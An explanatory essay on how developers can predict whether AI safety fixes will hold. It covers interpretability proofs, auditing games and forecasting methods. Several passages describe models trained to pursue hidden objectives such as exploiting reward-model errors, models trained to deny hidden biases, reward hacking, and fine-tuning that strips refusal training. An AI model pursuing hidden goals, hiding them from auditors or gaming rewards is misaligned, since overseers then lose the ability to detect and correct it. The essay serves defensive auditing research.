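Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether researchers could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models by giving answers that those models wrongly score highly. Four teams that didn't know this then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and didn't find it.

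This is good evidence that partial understanding can support an alarm, since no team came close to fully understanding the model. But the successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Nanda's team points out that a small fraction of the training documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A model that picked up a hidden objective by accident might have no such documents in its training data.

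The game also provides little evidence about how far to trust an audit that finds nothing. The model had a hidden objective, so the results can't be used to estimate how often an audit would raise a false alarm about a model without one. If the fourth team had treated its failure to find anything as evidence of safety, it would have been wrong.

Gao objects that many of the pragmatic approach's methods will certainly break at some point, and that their users are just hoping they last long enough. Nanda doesn't promise that they will. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead and that no single approach will guarantee alignment. Nanda instead proposes a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence. The portfolio will add less than it seems to if the methods share a blind spot.

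### Three explanations of one small network

If full understanding is possible anywhere, it should be possible in a tiny network that performs a task mathematicians understand completely. Three groups of researchers studied networks with a single hidden layer that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. For example, reversing the first three of the cards 1, 2, 3, 4 gives 3, 2, 1, 4, and then reversing all four gives 4, 1, 2, 3. The networks learned to combine any two of the 120 permutations of five objects. Researchers still use these networks, and *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains them on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs and tests them on the rest.

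Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed the first explanation in 2023. Mathematicians can represent each permutation as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. According to this explanation, the network learns such matrices and multiplies them.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same networks and described a different algorithm. In their account, most neurons each help check whether the combined permutation moves a card from one particular place to another, such as from place 1 to place 5. It does if the first permutation sends that card to the place from which the second takes a card to place 5. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts the value of the second permutation's place from the value of the first's, so the result is zero when the places match.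 Twenty-five checks, one for each combination of starting and ending place, identify any permutation of five cards.

Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal experiments and described the network as completely reverse-engineered. But they needed extensive work to understand why the earlier group had reached a different conclusion from the same networks, and they warned that it is hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting.

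They were right to be cautious, because Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both groups had overlooked. The network learns a small set of vectors, and each matrix only rearranges them among the same positions. This connects the two earlier explanations. The network does use the matrices, and because they can move each vector to only a few positions, each neuron takes only a few values, as Stander's group had observed.

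Both earlier groups had observed something real, so an alarm based on either explanation could have been correct. But an all-clear would have assumed that the explanation was complete, which the next paper showed was false. This is a risk whenever several explanations can fit the same network.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

To show that their explanation was more complete, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Researchers write a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works, then computes an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A wrong or incomplete explanation can weaken this guarantee but cannot make it false.

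Two such programs need no understanding. One always reports that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true but useless. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes too long for any realistic model. An explanation is valuable if it lets a program guarantee high accuracy with much less computation.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The transformers attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

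There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, but the program doesn't have to check them all if we know the mechanism. For example, because attention produces a weighted average, the network must get [12, 40, 7, 25] right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, such as [12, 40, 12, 25] and [7, 40, 7, 25]. The simpler sequences have the same largest number and the same last number, and contain at most one other number. A program can check all sequences of this simpler type far more quickly than it can check every input.

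Other programs save more computation by also simplifying parts of the network. If the explanation doesn't cover what a part does, the program has to use the worst case for that part. The table gives the results for four of the programs, averaged over the 151 transformers.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
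| Check only the simpler sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Also simplify parts of the network | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| The same, but ignoring that some parts barely vary | about 2 million | 34.9% | about 8,000 |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Trying every input treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Shorter proofs generally left fewer numbers unexplained, so they required more understanding.

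The last two rows show why proof length alone isn't a sufficient measure. Both proofs take about the same computation, but the one that uses an extra fact about the network guarantees twice the accuracy. Gross and colleagues also found that guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention more closely matched a simplified description. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses the tightness of the guarantee to test an explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof to test its simplicity. Researchers need both tests, because trying every input gives a perfect guarantee without explaining anything.

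For the permutation networks, the method distinguished between explanations that had each looked convincing. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier two explanations alone. With their own, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every pair. The guarantee was lower for the rest, so their explanation may also be incomplete.

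### Why the proofs don't scale

A 95.3% accuracy guarantee gives only weak assurance that the network is safe, though it is impressive for a proof that uses about four million times less computation than checking every input. It leaves about 790,000 inputs on which the network might be wrong, while the networks got only about 13,000 wrong on average. If wrong answers were dangerous, the developer would have to treat all 790,000 inputs as suspect.

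This gap grows quickly in larger networks because small errors in the explanation add up. Suppose the right answer leads by 50 points, and each of 100 components has an unexplained part that could add or subtract 1 point. If these parts vary independently, they will typically change the lead by about 10 points, so the network will almost always be right. But a proof has to allow for all 100 parts subtracting a point, which would wipe out the lead. Gross and colleagues had this problem even in a one-layer network. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

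They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate. A developer could instead estimate what the errors will typically do, rather than assume the worst, as the Alignment Research Center does in its work on rare failures. The estimate may be accurate, but it doesn't protect against a wrong explanation, which was the main reason to want a proof.

A proof also needs a precise definition of the behaviour it covers. Finding the largest of four numbers has a precise definition, but refusing dangerous requests is as hard to define for a proof as it is for a causal model.

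### The extrapolator's circle

An all-clear might not require explaining the whole network. The philosopher Daniel Steel considered a similar problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. A toxicologist who wants to apply results from rats to humans must know that the relevant mechanism works similarly in both. But someone who already knew the human mechanism that well wouldn't need the rat results. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

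He answers that researchers need to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. They can often skip early stages as well, because a difference there should affect the later ones. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect on mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, toxicologists can concentrate on how the liver processes the poison, since species are known to differ in this. Humans resemble rats more than mice in how they process it.

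A developer faces the same circular problem when extrapolating from a tested model to a fine-tuned copy, or from familiar inputs to new ones. Fine-tuned copies seem easier, because the developer can subtract one set of weights from the other to see what changed. This narrows the search greatly if the fix is confined to a few neurons, like the wrappers in the counting experiments. After a fix spread across every layer, like the one for toxicity, a list of changed weights would include practically the whole network and wouldn't show the developer which stages to compare.

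New inputs don't change the weights, so the developer has to compare activations. Huang and colleagues' method, counterfactual simulation, is close to what Steel recommends because it checks only the stage where the network uses a particular variable. Its weakness on exam questions shows where Steel's shortcut of skipping early stages fails. A false fact the network has learned affects the later stage but produces an ordinary value there, so the developer can't recognise the value as wrong without knowing the answer.

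Transformers make it even harder to decide which stages to skip, because information can bypass any single component through the running vector, which all later layers can read. Biologists can also use a long record of comparisons between species to see where differences usually arise, but language model researchers have no comparable record and would need to start a new one whenever the architecture or training method changed substantially.

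Small doubts about the skipped stages can add up to a large one. Suppose a mechanism has ten stages, the developer compares the two most suspicious, and each of the other eight has an independent 1% chance of differing in a way that matters. The chance that at least one differs is about 8%. If the mechanism has 100 stages and the developer again compares only two, the chance rises to about 63%.

Steel's condition is therefore realistic for a small change to a short, well-studied mechanism, as long as the new inputs occur naturally. Knowing where differences usually arise no longer helps under attack, because an attacker who knows which stages the developer compares can look for inputs that alter only a stage the developer doesn't compare.

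## How can one tell which kind of understanding a given fix needs?

Steel advised researchers to compare two mechanisms only where they are likely to differ. A developer can choose a source of warning similarly, by asking which condition is most likely to change after testing and which kind of understanding would then lead to a different prediction. The procedure below combines the evidence on all five kinds of understanding, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

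### A procedure for choosing

The developer starts with four questions:

1. What does the fix change: the training data, the weights, the activations or only the prompt?
2. Which change in conditions is most likely to defeat it?
3. Must the warning come before training, before release or while people are using the model?
4. Which weights, activations, data and earlier results can the developer examine?

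The second question matters most, because a source gives no warning about a change that doesn't affect its predictions. A circuit diagram looks the same whether a customer later fine-tunes the model on ten examples or 10,000, so it can't show how many examples would undo the fix. An over-optimisation curve gives the same forecast however users word their questions.

The other answers rule out some sources of understanding. Before training, nobody has the fine-tuned model that influence functions usually require. A company that uses another company's model over the internet may not have access to the weights, in which case it can use only behavioural tests and the regularities it can measure from them.

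| Change most likely to defeat the fix | First source to consult | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users word their questions differently | A verified causal model, if one covers the behaviour | Weights, and questions the model handles correctly |
| Further training on known data | Training-data attribution | The data, and a model similar to the one in training |
| Further training on unknown data | Models of training dynamics | Weights, and some trial runs |
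| Stronger optimisation of a proxy | Measured regularities | Trusted ratings at several strengths of optimisation |
| Someone edits the weights to undo the fix | Circuits and features | Weights from before and after the fix |
| A new generation of models | Measured regularities | Results from several earlier models |

The last row has the weakest support, since a trend from weaker models would have missed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

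After choosing a source, the developer writes down a forecast, the test that could contradict it with the least effort, and the result that would show the choice was wrong. But before starting any internal analysis, they should find out how much a good behavioural test would reveal for the same effort.

### Internal tools against behavioural tests

Recent comparisons favour the behavioural tests. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and measured how edits to the prompt changed it. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a function's output in 26 of 30 answers. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

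They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools to read the model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a tool that described activations in ordinary language, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models. The result was similar with agents from three companies, and it didn't change after another AI spent a night improving the prompts and settings.

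The tools usually detected both the edited part of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but they rarely connected them. The natural-language tool reported a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agents intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. Their finding therefore isn't evidence against steering, patching or counterfactual simulation. They also chose behaviours whose causes a prompt edit can reveal, and behavioural methods should do best on those.

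In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task closer to finding a flaw that safety tests had missed. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it. An agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all behavioural, had another model write many varied prompts and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

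The value of internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models. For models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had been only lightly trained not to confess, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Agents found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 1 of 16 without it, but they found it in 15 of 16 with each of two prompt-writing tools.

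A tool can also seem to read a model's internal state when it is only recovering the text. Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave a Qwen model complete and incomplete problems, then showed an oracle the model's activations on text snippets that were identical in both. The oracle classified both snippets the same way in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing information. On a small test of whether a user's opinion had swayed an answer, the oracle's AUC-ROC was 0.60. A simple probe scored 0.77, but that is probably too high because the researchers tested it on its own training data.

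An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. When Jakkli and colleagues asked one about topics censored in China, it sometimes revealed more when it was given no activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later version of the work, recommends removing the activations as a standard check.

There is evidence on the other side. The same oracle detected that researchers were steering a model to talk like a pirate before the model's text visibly changed. *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles beat every other method on two of three tests of uncovering a model's secrets. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers report that agents with the natural-language tool outperformed baselines on a deliberately misaligned model. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes modest reductions in vague and invented answers.

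Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference. Planting a secret through narrow fine-tuning adds an unusual concept to the activations, and a tool can detect it because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. A fix that fails on a rephrased question is probably more like the natural cases, so developers should expect these tools to work less well on it than on the planted examples.

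### A reward model under stronger optimisation

Suppose a developer uses a reward model to reduce a chatbot's false claims and is considering a much longer training run. The fix changes the weights, and it would most likely fail from too much optimisation against the reward model. The developer needs the warning before the long run and can pay people to check answers. The first source to consult is therefore an over-optimisation curve fitted to people's ratings.

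Best-of-n sampling is the easiest test to run, because people rate only the answer that the reward model picks, however many it picks from. Suppose the average rating, measured as the improvement over the starting model, is 0.61 with 4 answers, 0.80 with 16 and 0.83 with 64. The best-of-n formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found fits these ratings with α = 1 and β = 0.3, and predicts a fall to 0.66 with 1,024 answers. The developer records a forecast of 0.56 to 0.76, then collects ratings for answers chosen from 1,024.

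A rating of 0.30 would show that the curve was the wrong choice, or at least that it didn't extend that far. If most of the bad answers also shared one fault, such as invented citations, the developer should use a model of training dynamics. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure could then help predict how soon the model would exploit that fault.

Even if the forecast were correct, the developer would need a second one before approving the long run, because reinforcement learning follows a different curve. The second forecast would use ratings from several checkpoints of a short run.

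### A safety fine-tune that customers will train again

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests and will let customers download the weights. The main threat is that customers' fine-tuning will undo the refusals, and the developer needs a warning before release but can't see the customers' data. The natural place to look first is a theory of training dynamics. Elasticity predicts that fine-tuning will move the model back towards its behaviour before the refusal training, and the developer can measure how fast this happens in trial runs.

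The forecast should estimate the share of requests that become unsafe, because an average can hide serious failures. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) defines degradation on a prompt as the rise in the model's loss on the safe answer after fine-tuning. Suppose the loss rises by 2 on 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts and stays the same on the rest. The average rise is only 0.04, which a developer might well accept. But a rise of 2 makes the safe answer about seven times less likely, so the fix may have failed completely on those 20.

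A suitable forecast is that after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the model will give unsafe answers to at least 5% of the harmful requests it now refuses, in at least three of five typical uses. The easiest test is to do those five short fine-tuning runs. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that 100 examples can be enough to show the problem.

The choice of source would look wrong if the outcome depended mainly on the data. For example, training on 100 recipes might leave the refusals intact, while training on 100 mathematics problems removed most of them. The developer should then use training-data attribution to find out which kinds of data are dangerous, and warn customers about them.

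Trial runs can also help decide between explanations. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Another is that aligned models occupy a "safe basin" of weights, and further training can move them out of it. If the first is right, making the model begin with a refusal should restore much of its safety. If the second is right, damage should increase sharply once the weights have moved a certain distance.

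If customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can see the data, so attribution becomes the first source. Besides their own gradient method, Reddy and colleagues describe DataShield, which ranks examples by how far they shift activations along a direction that separates compliance from refusal. A developer who sees only the weight changes can use SafeLoRA. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), it compares those changes with the difference between the aligned and unaligned versions of the model, and corrects changes that don't match well enough.

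The developer can also monitor the model during training. *Learning to Stay Safe* estimates the safety risk throughout fine-tuning, using either an AI judge or activations recorded before the model answers, and restricts weight changes accordingly. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) goes further, arguing that in guard models, which check other models for harmful content, two internal measures can give warning of a collapse that the outputs don't reveal until it is complete. A developer can test this by sending a few hundred harmful requests at every checkpoint. If refusals start to fall as soon as the internal measures move, the measures add no lead time.

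### An unlearning fix that meets new wordings

Suppose a developer has trained a model to forget the plot of a copyrighted novel. The model passes a 40-question test, but users will word their questions differently. The developer has access to the weights and wants to know before release whether the fix will fail.

A verified causal model of the decision to withhold the plot is a reasonable first source, because its scores can differ between two wordings of the same question. But the evidence is thin. In Huang and colleagues' Harry Potter task, the causal model's advantage over a confidence score on rephrased questions was within the noise.

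The easiest test is to have another model write 25 rewordings of each question, then search the 1,000 answers for character and place names. Before looking at the answers, the developer scores each one by counterfactual simulation and predicts that the 100 lowest-scoring answers will contain at least half of the leaks. If 20 answers leak the plot, at least ten should be in that group, whereas 100 answers chosen at random would contain about two.

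If the lowest-scoring group contains only two or three leaks, the causal model was the wrong choice. The network may be making its decision in the usual way but failing to detect that the question is about the novel. The developer could then check whether leaking questions resemble permitted ones in features from earlier layers. The causal model was also unnecessary if a confidence score finds as many leaks as it does.

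The developer should also check whether the fix removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. One way is to fine-tune a copy of the model on half of the novel's chapters and then ask about the others. If the copy correctly describes events it could not have inferred from the chapters it saw, the fix only suppressed the knowledge, even if every rewording in the test produced a safe answer.

### A fix found by automated search

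Developers increasingly have AI agents look for fixes. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reported that such an agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic, provides more extensive evidence.

For each of ten alignment failures, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods and tried them on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks and could build on one another's work for up to 48 hours.

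A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have a geometric mean of 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a single benchmark.

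| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | What changed in the benchmark the agents never saw |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | Choices in text adventure games |
| Deception | 82% | A different incentive to deceive |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar type of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
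| Privacy violation | 57% | A different regulation, from a benchmark already in use |
| Power seeking | 41% | Different games, from a benchmark already in use |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Repeated pushback from the user |

Many of the winning methods used familiar techniques, such as training the model on its own better answers or on pairs of good and bad answers. The highest-scoring methods also worked on the unseen benchmarks. The researchers then used those benchmarks to choose among the leading methods and tried the chosen ones on larger models, where the gains persisted. They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over one, three or five turns. Models trained with these methods did better than the original models in almost every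 comparison. This is the cleanest evidence of generalisation, because nobody had used Petri to choose the methods.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that people closed 20% of the gap on deception and the agents closed 85%. The paper gives 82% for the agents.

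The checks for side effects were fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. These methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. In this experiment, however, the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the score no longer provided an independent check.

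When a developer adopts such a fix, the best source of warning to start with depends on what happens next. The most immediate threat is the upward bias from selecting the best of about 150 noisy scores. If the methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the bias would be about 8 points. A measured regularity suits this problem because the agents have already produced the data for it. Chen and colleagues found that Petri scores tended to improve as benchmark scores rose.

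The developer could take 20 methods from across the rankings, test their saved models on a new benchmark, and fit a line relating the two scores. The line might predict that the winning method will close 45 to 60% of the gap on the new benchmark. The quickest test is to retrain the winner three times with different random seeds, which takes about 90 minutes, and run the new benchmark on the resulting models.

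If the result is far below the line, the search has probably exploited something specific to the original benchmarks. The developer should then examine the winner's training data. A line may also work poorly for an unusual method. In the sycophancy experiment, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic approach. When the researchers required more originality, the new winner scored at least as well on the benchmarks but worse on the Petri audit.

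Neither the new benchmark nor the original study tests the effect of later training. If the model will go through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks after the fix, the developer also needs to forecast from training dynamics whether the fix will last, using safety tests at several checkpoints of a trial run.

### When to combine sources

Combining sources helps most when they fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025) make this point about alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together.

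Dung and Mai judged whether each of seven techniques was vulnerable to seven conditions, such as early deception by the model or a sudden jump in its abilities. RLHF was vulnerable to five. Two related methods, one that replaces human feedback with AI feedback and one that uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, had the same five weaknesses and one more. Adding either to RLHF would therefore remove none of its weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to models generalising badly from their alignment training. These are exploratory judgements about broad categories, as they stress, so the counts can't be used to estimate a probability of failure.

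The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose 20% of fixes fail, and a source flags 80% of those failures along with 10% of sound fixes. The table shows how much a second source with the same error rates would add.

| Evidence | Chance that the fix will fail |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 67% |
| Two alarms from independent sources | 94% |
| Two alarms from sources that always agree | 67% |
| No alarm from one source | 5.3% |
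| No alarm from two independent sources | 1.2% |
| No alarm from two sources that always agree | 5.3% |

Two sources are "independent" here if, once we know whether a fix will fail, an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. Developers can't assume that two methods are independent just because they have different names. Monitoring a model with a persona feature and screening its training data with a persona vector both depend on the failure involving a known character trait. Both could miss a model that starts to cheat without its activations becoming more "evil". A forecast of rare failures and a line relating two test scores can both be wrong if users change their habits.

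For the model that customers will fine-tune, a better pair of checks would be a gradient-based screen of the data and a trial fine-tuning run followed by behavioural tests. The screen might miss harm that builds up across many ordinary examples, but the trial run would include it. The screen could also find a rare dangerous example that a small trial run might leave out. If their results differ, the developer also learns where to look next.

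### A fair contest between sources

Few of these choices rest on direct comparisons, because researchers have mostly tested each source on different models and failures. A prospective contest could provide such comparisons. The organisers would collect perhaps 100 fixes, including many that they expect to hold, and state which behaviour each fix should prevent and how often that behaviour must occur for the fix to count as having failed. They should train the models in different ways, since the usefulness of internal tools in *AuditBench* depended so much on training.

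Each team would use one kind of understanding, or a combination, and have the same amount of computation and working time. One team would use only behavioural tests. Every team could run any experiments on the original model, including interventions. The organisers would announce the type of shift, such as rewording or further fine-tuning, but keep the questions and data secret.

Before the organisers applied the shift, each team would register its probability that each fix would fail, and where or when it expected the failure. The organisers would then apply the shift to every fix, including those that no team had flagged, so that they could count the missed failures.

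They would need at least three scores:

- **Accuracy.** The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the fix failed and 0 if it held. If 20 of the 100 fixes fail, a team that gives every fix a 20% chance scores 0.16. A useful source has to score lower than that, and lower than the behavioural team.
- **Lead time.** For further training, this is the number of steps between the warning and the failure. For a release decision, it may be enough to record whether the warning came in time.
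- **False alarms.** Each team would set its threshold in advance. The organisers would report both the share of sound fixes it flagged and the share of its alarms that were wrong.

A team could get an excellent lead time by warning about every fix on the first day, so the organisers should publish the three scores together. They should also keep the borderline cases. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as having an effect if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change was at most 15. Excluding the edits in between gave them clear labels, but developers also have to deal with fixes that only partly fail.

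Even 100 fixes would give only a rough estimate of a team's catch rate. If 20 of them failed and the team caught 16 of those failures, the 95% interval for its true catch rate would run from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to tell two good methods apart.

Automated research could supply more cases. Chen and colleagues already require each agent to write a short paper about its method, and freeze it before anyone sees the results. They collected 1,601 methods this way. If each agent also had to forecast in its paper how the method would do on an unseen benchmark and after further training, researchers would have a large set of predictions for little extra work.
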